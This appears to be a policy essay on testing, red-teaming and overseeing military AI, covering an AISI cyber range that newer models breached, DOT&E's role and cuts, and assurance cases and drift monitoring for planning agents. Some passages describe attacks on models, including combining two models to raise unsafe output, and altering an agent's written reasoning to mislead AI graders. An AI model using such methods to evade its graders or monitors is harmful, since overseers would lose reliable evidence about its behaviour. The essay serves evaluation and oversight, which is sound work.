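On 1 December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a civilian body, published results from a simulated company network that it had hardened against intruders. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never managed to take control of the network, while two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in every run they completed. Evaluators with only the older model could have reported that the network was secure.

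The institute cautioned that nobody was defending the network and that a mistake in its router gave the newer models a better starting position than intended. Their success therefore doesn't show that they could break into a well-defended military network. Still, it shows how much a finding of no weaknesses can depend on who is attacking.

The value of a clean report depends on the team's detection power, the chance that it would find a serious weakness if there were one. Suppose officers start out thinking it equally likely that a system has such a weakness or doesn't:

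| Chance that the team would find the weakness | Chance that the weakness exists after the team finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |

With the weakest team, a month of work barely changes the officers' estimate. And usually nobody knows which row applies.

Planted faults can help to check how well a red team finds flaws. Someone outside both the red team and the developer puts known faults into a test copy of the system, and the red team searches it without knowing how many there are or where. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) describes a similar check on automatic monitors, in which testers simulate a hidden flaw in a model and see whether the monitor detects it.

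If the team finds 12 of 20 planted faults, its detection power is about 60 percent, give or take 18 points at 90 percent confidence. Suppose it also finds nine real faults. If those are 60 percent of the total, there are about 15, and about six remain undiscovered. Given the uncertainty in the 60 percent, about three to twelve could remain. A team that finds 12 planted faults and no real ones has given decent evidence that the system has few faults of the kinds planted.

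That last condition matters because people can plant only faults they have thought of, and the real ones may be harder to find, which would make the estimate of what remains too low. One partial remedy is to put back real faults that developers found and fixed in earlier versions. Organizers should also spread the planted faults across sensors, data, documents and operators, and count each group separately. A team could find 12 of 20 planted faults overall but none of the five that involve operators. Finding none of five is compatible with a detection power of up to 37 percent for that group, so the team's failure to report any operator faults would be very weak evidence that none exist.

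Planted faults could also help decide who is qualified to red-team military AI. According to Bastian's slides, no defense organization had proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams. Certification could reasonably start with a record of how many planted faults a team found in earlier systems.

### Terms for the red team

A red team's ability to find flaws depends largely on who is on it and what it may do, which the organizers decide before the work begins. The developer shouldn't choose the team or edit its report. The Bureau of Ordnance tested its own torpedoes, and the Patriot program office helped score its own missile. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urges the Pentagon to run its own tests instead of relying on vendor-led evaluations. But a red team can also have a stake in the result. SABER's government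 team both carries out attacks and measures how well they worked, so a separate group should at least check the measurements.

Developers still have to help, because a team that starts without any access may spend its whole week finding a way in. SABER's solicitation promised no passwords or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in advance, but DARPA later told bidders that the exercises would compare four levels of access, from full to almost none. This is a good design, because the meaning of a result depends on how much access the team had. If a team with full access finds no weakness, that is fairly strong evidence of security. Any weakness it does find is real, but an enemy might not be able to reach it. A weakness that a team can exploit with almost no access needs fixing urgently.

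Time limits in the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. In the British test, half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took 42.6 hours or longer, so a one-day limit would have turned at least half of its successes into failures. An enemy may have years, so organizers who can't run a long test can give the red team more access to make up for some of the missing time.

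The red team must also be free to win. The constraints on Van Riper in 2002 were the extreme case, but narrower rules also limit what an exercise can show. In SABER, the red team may interfere with the AI that guides a vehicle, but tampering directly with the steering doesn't count. This helps DARPA isolate weaknesses in the AI. A real enemy will use whatever method is easiest, so a good result wouldn't show that the vehicle is secure. Before the system goes to a unit, another exercise should let the red team stop the mission by any means a likely opponent would have.

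Officials have good reason to keep the findings from the public, because a detailed report would help an attacker. But the developer needs the details to fix the system, and whoever decides whether to field it needs them unedited. The units that will use it need at least a plain account of when not to trust it. Too much secrecy can do harm, as it did with the magnetic exploder. SABER's red team will share feedback with the systems' owners, but making the systems more robust is outside the program, so someone else has to make sure the repairs happen.

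After a repair, the red team should repeat the attack that worked and then try variations, because the developer may have blocked only the version in the report. Testers need to rerun the ordinary performance tests too, because a filter that keeps out misleading documents may also keep out good intelligence. Repairs can also expose another fault, as they did with the Mark 14 torpedo.

Retraining a model can change any part of its behavior, so it requires broader retesting than changing a label on a screen. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) argues that AI which keeps learning in service needs continued testing. Testers can rerun automated attacks after every update and repeat the slower field tests when a change affects sensors, operators or the model itself. They should keep some of the attacks secret from the developer.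 Otherwise the developer can train the model to pass those particular tests, and later passes will be weaker evidence that the model can withstand attacks.

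## Independent operational testing and who decides on fielding

Even if a red team proves that a drone is easy to fool, someone still has to decide whether soldiers get it. That person has often asked for the system, budgeted for it and praised it in public, and so has reasons to play down a bad result. In 1983 the US Congress tried to counter this by creating a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation inside the Pentagon, who oversees operational testing and reports the results to both the defense secretary and Congress.

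### What the office can and can't do

Before 1983 each service ran its own operational tests and reported the results through the same chain of command that was buying the weapon. Members of Congress from both parties suspected that officers softened bad results, and they created the Operational Test and Evaluation office over the Pentagon's objections. MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* reports that the president nominates the office's director and the Senate confirms the choice. The director's career therefore shouldn't depend on the service whose weapon is under test.

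The office can set policy for operational tests across the Pentagon and must approve the test plan for every major weapon program, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). The services still run the tests. By law, they can't move a major weapon beyond small-scale production until they have finished testing it and the director has reported whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The law also keeps the manufacturer's employees out of an operational test, except in jobs they would also do in war. That rule would have excluded the developers who sat beside the crews in the DASH trials.

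But the director has no veto, so after a bad report the officials in charge of buying weapons can still field the system, and Congress can still pay for it. The report mainly makes it harder for them to say later that they didn't know, which works only if people can read it. According to the *Final Letter on GAO review of DOTE* (2026) from Senator Warren's office, the law requires the director to send Congress an unclassified version of any classified report.

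The Sergeant York, a radar-guided antiaircraft gun on a tank chassis, was an early case. The Army had spent about $1.8 billion on it when the new office reviewed its operational tests in 1985. That August, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled it, saying the tests had shown that further improvements wouldn't be worth the cost. By then, Soviet helicopters could fire missiles from beyond the gun's range, so part of the trouble was in the third link of the chain, because the enemy had adapted before the weapon reached the field. As Congress had intended, the office's director reported on the tests and Weinberger made the decision. The test results were probably not his only reason, though, since the press had been mocking the gun for years.

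### Which rules bind

For autonomous weapons, the main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive allows weapons that select and attack targets without further human action if commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", which amounts to a test of the third link. They must test it again if machine learning or anything else changes how it operates. Operators must also have adequate training and doctrine that explain what the weapon can't do.

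Three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it before fielding. The policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the research chief before development and the acquisition chief before fielding. The test director only has a representative in the working group that advises them. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need, but the defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

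The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms, cyber tools or systems that aren't weapons. It therefore probably doesn't cover a tool like Maven, which recommends targets but doesn't fire at them, even though a wrong recommendation can lead to as many deaths as a faulty missile.

Some of the other rules are much weaker. GAO distinguishes between policy, which people must follow, and guidance, which they can generally ignore.

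| Rule | What it asks for | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Operational test law, 1983 and later | Approved test plans and a report on major weapons | Yes, and only Congress can change it |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Realistic tests and senior approval for autonomous weapons | Yes, but the Pentagon can rewrite it |
| Manual for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, December 2024 | Procedures for planning and running the tests | Yes, but the Pentagon can rewrite it |
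| Guidebook for developmental tests of AI, February 2025 | Advice on testing data, models and whole systems | No |
| Responsible AI memo, 2021 | Oversight, verification and monitoring after fielding | Not in practice |

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because outputs are unpredictable, small changes in the input can matter a great deal, and developers keep changing the system. These problems also make it hard to generalize from any particular test. The guidebook leaves the special problems of generative AI for later editions, so when the Pentagon began giving language models to its staff, its main guide to developmental testing of AI didn't fully cover them.

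A Senate bill would write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents and share details of its safety tests, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It is uncertain whether the bill will pass.

### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to drop every function that the law doesn't require. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, or 45 in total. A defense official told DefenseScoop that it had employed 82 civilians and 12 military staff, or 94 in total.

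The staff figures alone understate what the office lost. In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2025), both former directors of the office, put the cut at 80 percent of its resources. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). That would be almost $6 million for each of the 52 civilian jobs, so most of the saving must have come from something else, probably the contractors who did much of the office's analysis.

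War on the Rocks reports that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. Some of these may be small programs that a service can safely test by itself, and the count doesn't show which ones carried the most risk. Hegseth also named Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, to perform the director's duties. Quade was still doing so in March 2026, when he signed DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). He has less protection than a Senate-confirmed director because the secretary can replace him more easily.

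Quade writes that the office has kept its objectivity and independence. He also promises to overhaul its policies and manuals and to use more data from earlier stages, including contractors' tests. This could save a lot of time, because testers needn't repeat measurements already made well. But contractors' data mostly bear on the first link, so the office would still need separate evidence about ordinary crews and an enemy who fights back.

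### New models within 30 days

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued a strategy to make the Pentagon an "AI-first" force. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes two parts of it that affect testing. Vendors should be able to deploy their newest models to the military within 30 days of public release, and the Pentagon will treat this as a primary criterion when it buys AI. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, including those for testing and certification.

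The board can't waive the 1983 law, but that law's strictest requirements apply to major weapon programs, and a subscription to a language model usually isn't one. Much of the testing such a model would get depends on rules the board can waive.

The 30-day target also creates a lot of work. In May the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, according to War on the Rocks. If each company releases a new model every four months, testers will face 24 models a year, or two a month. Software can rerun a set of questions on each model overnight, but a trial with dozens of human crews takes much longer. The director's 45 people also oversee tests of fighters, submarines and missiles.

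President Donald Trump's 5 June memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), is more balanced than its critics suggest. The one-month deadline that War on the Rocks blames on it comes from the January strategy. The memorandum calls for giving staff the most advanced models "without delay", but it also requires rigorous testing and defines robustness to include performance outside the conditions a system was designed for. It gave the Pentagon, working through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard test methods for AI. It doesn't mention the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, and it makes a proposed AI test range conditional on funding that Congress has yet to provide.

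The memorandum also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. No updated version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 directive is still the best guide to the rules, though officials want to change it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told senators in May that it "absolutely needs updating", citing new threats and lessons from the war with Iran. The Cipher Brief reports that he expected the rules to differ by level of risk and to change more often.

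Doctrine changed before either the directive or the test methods did. In April the military revised its manual for choosing targets, adding a chapter on future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the manual states that AI will shorten the time from spotting a target to attacking it and raise the tempo of operations. These are assumed effects. A military spokesperson said the revision drew on exercises and wargames, but the Pentagon hasn't published them, so outsiders can't tell whether any could have produced the opposite result. The manual isn't public either. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, but that describes current practice, not the future systems in the new chapter.

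### What GAO found inside the projects

An October 2026 GAO report on responsible AI examined ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. National Public Radio summarized the report in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. One official from each project answered a survey. Six said their team had identified risks in using the system in operations. Three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after fielding, and four said their system's requirements weren't aligned with the principles of the 2021 memo.

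Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for all 300, and some were at an early stage, when "don't know" is a reasonable answer. But if three people can't say who will oversee their systems, the Pentagon has no reliable procedure for this. The division that should help them could hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February. The Pentagon agreed to clarify the oversight office's responsibilities and address the staff shortage, but hadn't done either by 22 October.

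War on the Rocks adds that this division began building clearer test procedures in the spring, then lost staff to a buyout program and an order to return to the office. It concludes that nobody in the Pentagon can now independently evaluate generative AI on the scale required. The article argues for more funding, but the staff numbers support its conclusion.

### Britain and China

Britain has no official with the American director's combination of legal independence and a duty to report to the legislature. Its Ministry of Defence issued a binding internal directive on AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. The directive covers AI of every kind, including planning and targeting aids, so it is broader than Directive 3000.09. Under it, a senior officer in each main part of the ministry is responsible for AI, and teams are expected to test a system throughout its life. This oversight is less independent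 than the American director's because the officers work for the organizations that want the AI, and the ministry can change the directive without asking Parliament.

Much less is known about China. In February 2022, its Central Military Commission put into force new regulations on testing military equipment, which include operational tests. But China publishes nothing like the American director's annual report, so outsiders can't see how often a bad result delays a weapon, or whether the tests of AI are any good. The White House asserts in its June memorandum that competitors use military AI with "little regard for appropriate human oversight", but offers no evidence there. American officials may have secret evidence, but on the public record, the claim that China gains time by testing less is an assumption.

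### The argument about speed

Hegseth's case for speed begins with the race against other countries. He said in January that moving too slowly is a bigger risk to the United States than "imperfect alignment". GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes his strategy as calling on the Pentagon to "weaponize learning speed". On this view, a force learns what a tool is good for by using it, and if it waits for a finished test report, it ends up testing an obsolete model. Hegseth also said that barriers in areas including testing now count as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

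The delays he complains about are real. GAO found in 2025 that 79 major weapon programs were expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver their first capability, up from 10 years in 2019. War on the Rocks reports that a single security approval for software can take 12 to 18 months, by which time the vendor may have replaced the model several times.

Testing may not cause most of the delay. According to GAO, programs start with optimistic assumptions, and schedules slip when tests expose them. Cutting the tests would leave the weapons' problems unfixed. GAO does think the Pentagon tests too late, and its 13 recommendations include involving testers when a program begins and testing in repeated short rounds with users. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven and rejected one.

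Schmidt and Guertin agree that testing has to get faster and want more automation and simulation. But they argue that automated tools aren't ready to replace experienced testers, and that independent tests have repeatedly found serious flaws that demonstrations and contractors' reports had missed. They also claim that cutting tests can slow adoption because commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits they don't know.

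That last claim is weaker than the rest. Commanders used Maven on a huge scale during Epic Fury, though there was no recent public evidence of its accuracy. The Israeli targeting study found plenty of reluctance, so distrust can happen, but a force at war may well adopt an untested tool quickly. The better argument for testing is that fast adoption spreads an undiscovered fault to every unit at once.

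How much a force learns from using a weapon depends on whether its users can see their mistakes. A pilot whose attack drone carries a camera often knows within seconds whether it hit the truck, and can report a jammed radio the same evening, so frequent use probably teaches a force more about the drone than a slow formal test would. A planner who approves a wrong entry in a target database may never find out. Submarine crews had a similar problem with the Mark 14 torpedo because its faults masked one another. When users can't see a tool's errors, a force needs someone to look for them.

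The race with China is also a weaker reason to skip tests than it first seems. Michael told senators that the United States leads in AI by six to twelve months. If the Pentagon tests every new model for a month before using it, its forces are always one month behind the newest model, but the gap doesn't grow with each release. That month is between a twelfth and a sixth of the lead. It may be too long to wait for software needed tonight to defend a base against drones, but testing a tool that recommends air strikes is worth the delay.

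A counter-drone memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September handles urgent cases sensibly. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, officials must weigh the risk of delay along with the risk of use, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Where testing indicates low or manageable risk, they issue a conditional or time-limited approval while the paperwork continues. They must also accept test results from other services instead of repeating the work. The same approach could suit AI tools, provided that approvals expire if nobody produces the missing evidence. An official who fields a system despite a bad test report should also have to sign an explanation.

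### Letting exercises and combat decide

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a new four-star headquarters for drones and robots. He called the project that will create it Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English archers with longbows beat a larger French army. France went on to win the war, as Vincent (2026) points out in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The first three links held for the longbow at Agincourt, but the fourth failed.

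The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, want to begin operating the command by 1 October 2027 and to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January. In a letter of 19 October they wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut." They also promised not to declare systems "ready on paper", MeriTalk reports. Tying money to results is a much better principle than funding whatever a service has already put in its budget. After the Army's Task Force XXI experiment in 1997, the Pentagon sped up the program even though its own test office had found no benefit.

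The plan still leaves open who will judge the results. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a joint task force for autonomous warfare would handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own operational test authority. Either way, the organization that promotes the robots would also help decide whether they work, as General McNair both promoted antitank guns and helped judge them in 1941. Support in Congress for the command is uncertain, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*, but West and Strasiser write that Hegseth can delegate existing powers if no law passes.

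The question is urgent because the Pentagon asked for $55 billion for its autonomous warfare group in fiscal year 2027, up from $225 million the year before. If it spends much of this on many cheap drone models, each may be too small to count as a major program and so fall outside the director's review. Congress could prevent this by placing whole families of drones under the director's oversight.

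A competition can show which of five drones is best, but all five may be worse than the artillery a brigade already has, so organizers need to include the current equipment as a baseline. A drone can also win a competition in which the opposing side isn't allowed to jam it. A real enemy can jam it in combat, but that evidence comes only after units depend on the weapon, and people may score the results inaccurately, as the Army did with Patriot in 1991. The director's small staff could do the most good here by approving the scoring rules before each competition, making sure units keep their recordings, and checking a random sample of claimed hits.

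The Army's share of the plan resembles the test division it built for air assault in 1963. Each of its five corps will try out autonomous equipment and tactics and recommend how to use them, according to an October announcement in Soldier Systems Daily. One will test an artillery battery, another an armored reconnaissance company, and another a company that clears obstacles. The Army intends to spread the concepts only after these experiments validate them. Testing first is right, though the word "validate" suggests that some officers already know which answer they want. The announcement doesn't mention an opposing force or an outside evaluator, but the Army can still add both before the first unit takes the field.

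## Designing a test program for a military AI system

An opposing force free to act as it chooses and an outside evaluator would improve the tests of almost any weapon. Tests of AI agents need more than that, because agents have much freedom in how they work and many keep memories from one job to the next. In June 2026 the Department of War announced Agent Network, a program to use such agents for battle management and targeting. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" and also "aggressive timelines". Rigorous testing would be hard even without tight deadlines, because testers still lack good methods for evaluating much of what an agent does.

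### What ordinary tests assume

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, read 26 public documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies. They picked out 240 test practices and worked out the assumptions behind each one about the system under test. They found eight assumptions, in four groups, and argue that all eight hold less well for agents. Most of their reasoning is easy to follow in a concrete case, but they inferred it from how agents and tests work and ran no experiments, so it can't establish how often agents will go wrong. Secret programs may also have solved some of the problems.

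Testers can never try everything, so they sort the possibilities into classes and try a few from each. If a gun is accurate at its shortest and longest range, it will probably be accurate in between. An AI agent's actions are harder to classify. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent that assigns units across a theater of war proposes two changes. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit guarding the main attack an hour before the attack starts. Both would be classed as unit reassignments, so a tester who had tried the maintenance move would count the disastrous one as covered.

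A task's difficulty is also a poor guide to whether an AI system will complete it. According to *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, published in War on the Rocks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task on all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a much older model had solved.

The agent also chooses which data to read. For example, an agent that tracks ships and aircraft around a naval force decides which sensors to query, so it partly determines how complete the picture looks. An agent can also be connected to more systems after testing, such as an ally's system that has its own rules about who may authorize what.

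Testing also relies on the system behaving the same way each time. Two staffs that give a planning agent the same problem may get different plans, because small differences in early steps grow as later steps build on them. Errors accumulate too, as with the linked tools in the DASH trials. If each step had a 99 percent chance of being right, a 40-step plan would be entirely right only 67 percent of the time.

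Memory makes this worse, because the naval agent passes its own guesses to the next watch along with the sensor data, and the new officer can't tell them apart. Nobody has changed the software, so no rule requires a retest. The agent's goal can also shift. If it reorders a campaign's priorities, it may have correctly interpreted new intelligence or misinterpreted the commander, and an observer can't always tell which.

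Armed forces usually test the parts of a system first and rely on those results when they test the whole. This can miss faults that arise only when the parts work together. A planning agent might assign supply, air strikes and reconnaissance to three subagents. Each could return a sound plan, but if the plans assume different timetables, the fault appears only when the agent combines them. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43 percent of the time by combining two AI models, but less than 3 percent of the time with either model alone. The experiment didn't involve a military system, but it shows that components that seem safe when tested separately can be unsafe together.

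Finally, most policies assume that a person can supervise the AI. The faster the agent that assigns units writes proposals, the more an officer has to check, so the officer has the least time for each one when the fighting is heaviest. The approval rate doesn't reveal this problem, because it rises both when the agent improves and when the officer stops reading. Richard and colleagues recommend recording how often officers reject a proposal and why.

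### The assurance case

Suppose an army is buying an AI agent that drafts plans for a brigade staff. It reads intelligence, unit reports and supply records, passes parts of the problem to subagents, and writes three possible plans. It can't send orders. The staff corrects the plans and the commander picks one.

The US Army has an experimental planning tool called COA-GPT (a "COA", or course of action, is a possible plan). DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes its part in a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. Its developers hope it will cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but the announcement gives no results, so this effect is still an assumption. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) reports little research on fitting AI into the formal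 planning procedures that staffs follow.

An assurance case for the brigade's agent would contain many entries like this one:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | At least 99 percent of the agent's plans use only units that the brigade commands |
| Evidence | Testers checked 230 drafts and found no plan with this error |
| Argument | Drafts in the field will resemble the test drafts, because the model, tools, data and missions are the same |

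The claim is clear, and the evidence supports it at 90 percent confidence for the conditions of the test. The argument that the result will hold in later use is weak. Six months later, the agent's memory contains 200 planning sessions, including some with a tank company that has since returned to another brigade, and none of the 230 test drafts involved such a memory. Richard and colleagues warn that an army can complete every test its procedures require and still have no good reason to expect the same behavior in the field.

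One remedy is a simple program that compares each plan with the official list of the brigade's units and blocks any plan that uses others. The claim would then no longer depend on the agent's memory, but somebody would have to keep the list up to date, which nobody did for the school in Minab.

Richard and colleagues conclude that public methods can't support a broad claim such as "the agent plans reliably". They propose ten narrower claims that testers could support as the methods mature:

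| Claim | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent suits one stated role and setting | Scenarios sampled from a written description of that setting, as with self-driving cars | War is harder to describe in advance than roads and weather |
| Testers can recognize a bad plan that looks fine | Checks of each step as well as the result | Checking takes a lot of labor |
| Software checks dangerous actions before they happen | Precise rules that block forbidden actions | Broad goals don't translate into precise rules |
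| Testers can tell a real change from ordinary variation | Many runs of the same task | A good average can hide bad cases |
| They can find the cause of a change and judge it | Logs, replays and deliberate changes to the agent's memory | Logs show what the agent used, which may not be the cause |
| Corrections reach every part of the system in time | Tracing and repairing everything that relied on a false entry | Damage can spread faster than repairs |
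| Testers can measure how the whole differs from its parts | Trials of the assembled system in several arrangements | The methods are immature |
| They can observe and test messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages | Standards for these messages are still emerging |
| They can trace a failure to its source | Known faults planted at each handoff | Checks at a handoff miss errors that look normal |
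| They can detect new behavior that emerges from the group | Long-term monitoring | Nobody has validated the alarm levels |

The claims about a stated role, blocked actions and ordinary variation look the easiest to support. Claims about groups of agents are much harder to support. In seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effect was smaller than the variation between runs.

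Testers can use another AI to grade the system's performance. An AI grader can read long logs quickly, but in the first expert-annotated benchmark of such graders, none did well on every kind of task. In another study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the graders' false-positive rates by up to 90 percent. Richard and colleagues would use AI graders to explore and to sort cases for people to examine, but not to certify a system.

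They don't assess whether people can supervise an agent, because that would take experiments on people, which lie outside the practices they reviewed. They also argue that nobody can judge whether an officer trusts an agent too much before measuring how well the agent performs. This is a large gap, because governments rely heavily on human oversight in their promises about military AI. The test program therefore has to include trials of whether real staffs can supervise an agent.

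### Writing down the promise

Before any test, the army should write down the effect it assumes the system will have, in terms that a test result could contradict. For the brigade's agent, the statement might read: "A staff using the agent will issue a workable order in three hours instead of six, with no increase in serious mistakes, even when the enemy tries to deceive it. The brigade will therefore accomplish its missions more often."

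| Part of the promise | Baseline | Result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Three hours instead of six | The same staffs using their normal methods | The agent saves less than one hour |
| No more serious mistakes | Their normal orders, which judges grade without knowing who wrote them | The share of orders with a serious mistake rises by 5 points or more |
| It works despite deception | The same staffs facing the same tricks without the agent | Staffs with the agent believe more of the false reports |
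| More missions accomplished | Brigades without the agent | They do just as well |

These limits are judgments, and a different army might reasonably choose others, but somebody outside the program needs to approve them before the tests. If the agent saves two hours, it has fallen short but may still be worth having, and the doctrine should then use that figure. If the results are too uncertain to tell, the claim remains unproved.

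Without a baseline, almost any AI tool can seem like a major improvement. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) quotes an American officer at an exercise in Morocco who said a decision had taken three minutes but might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. He was comparing it with a rough memory of different work. In its January strategy, the Department of War (2026) plans to allocate funding partly by how much people use each AI system, but a popular planning tool can still produce bad plans. The department will also review the funding of exercises and experiments that don't "meaningfully incorporate AI". Organizers should therefore test staffs with and without the agent in the same experiment, so that budget offices don't mistake the baseline for an exercise that ignores AI.

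The opponent should be an experienced commander with a staff, who knows that the brigade has the agent and who has had time to study it. This commander may plant false reports, jam the network and change plans halfway through. In half the games the opponent should have an agent too, because the brigade may lose its speed advantage once both sides plan faster.

### From component trial to free play

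The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives a sensible order for operational tests of AI. Testers examine the model, then the model inside its system, then the human-machine team, and they keep testing once the system is in use. The manual excludes generative AI, so it doesn't cover an agent built on a language model, but the order suits one well. The brigade's agent could go through five stages:

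| Stage | What it must show before the next one | Evidence or judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Component trial: the agent alone, on planning problems its developers haven't seen | At least 90 percent of drafts are workable, and testers know which kinds of problem it fails | Evidence supports repeated runs; 90 percent is a judgment |
| 2. Integration trial: real data feeds, subagents and a failing network | Testers can trace planted faults, the agent reports missing data, and operators can restore an earlier version within an hour | Mostly judgment, because the methods are new |
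| 3. Staff trial: people alone, the agent alone and both together | Staffs with the agent are faster, make no more serious mistakes and catch most planted errors | Strong evidence for the design; the limits are judgments |
| 4. Red team and wargame: a free opponent and simulated forces | Deception doesn't refute the promise, and developers have fixed the serious faults | Strong evidence that the opponent must be free; how long to search is a judgment |
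| 5. Free-play field exercise: a whole brigade with its own radios and tired officers | The staff still uses the agent, and can plan without it when it fails | Good evidence that the field reveals new problems; how far one exercise generalizes is a judgment |

The cheap stages come first, so that a bad agent fails before it takes up a brigade's time. If developers change the agent to fix a fault, it goes back at least one stage.

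In the component trial, testers could run 50 problems ten times each. An average success rate of 90 percent might mean that the agent succeeds nine times in ten on every problem, or that it always succeeds on 45 and never on five. The second case is less of a problem if all five are river crossings, because the army can tell staffs to plan those themselves. An agent with a memory might retain information from the test, so testers should use a fresh copy each time and delete it afterward. The Department of Defense recommends adding mathematical proof to physical testing. A proof could show that the program that checks the unit list always works as designed, though not that a plan is good.

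In the integration trial, testers could enter the wrong weight limit for a bridge and see which plans change. If the supply subagent sends tanks across that bridge, they should be able to trace the error to that entry. They should also give two subagents conflicting start times and check whether the final plan shows the conflict.

Grading is the hard part of the staff trial because, as *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* points out, military planning rarely has a single correct answer. Judges can still agree on many serious mistakes, such as a plan in which a tank battalion will run out of fuel halfway. They should look for these mistakes and leave the wargame to determine which workable plan is best.

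Even the field exercise can't settle the last part of the promise. If the agent raised the share of missions that brigades accomplish from 50 to 60 percent, the army would need about 300 battles with the agent and 300 without to detect the improvement, given the same risks of error as in the earlier comparison trials. At six battles per visit to a training center and one brigade a month, this would take more than eight years, and the agent would be obsolete long before the end. The field exercise can reveal only large effects, such as a staff that stops using the agent by the second night, so most of the evidence on winning must come from wargames with simulated forces.

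Officers can draft the doctrine during testing, as long as they mark each sentence in the manual with the test stage that supports it. A commander could then see that the army has measured the time saved with real staffs, but that the claim about winning more battles is still a judgment.

### Limited fielding and monitoring

After the exercise, the army could give the agent to two brigades for defensive plans and road movements, but not yet for choosing artillery targets. Officers would check every plan. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which people check the agents' work daily, retrain the agents when necessary and gradually let them do more on their own. This is a sensible start, but the army should set the criteria for giving the agent more freedom beforehand, because commanders may otherwise decide after a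 few quiet weeks that it is ready for busier periods.

Staffs should keep a record of rejected plans, and plan without the agent once a month to stay in practice. The army also has to notice when the agent changes. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the system, including its memory, from when it passed its tests, and regularly giving that copy a sample of the inputs that the fielded agent receives.

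Suppose two runs of the frozen copy choose the same main route on 85 percent of problems. If the fielded agent agrees with the copy on 42 of 50 problems (84 percent), its planning seems unchanged. If it agrees on only 30 (60 percent), the shortfall from 85 percent is about five standard errors, so its memory has almost certainly changed how it plans. Officers will have to look at the plans to find out whether the change is good, since the agent may have learned, for example, which local roads flood.

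The army should always compare the agent with the original copy, not just with last week's results. An agent that drifts by one point a week would pass every weekly comparison and still be 25 points from the original after half a year.

### Retesting and expiry dates

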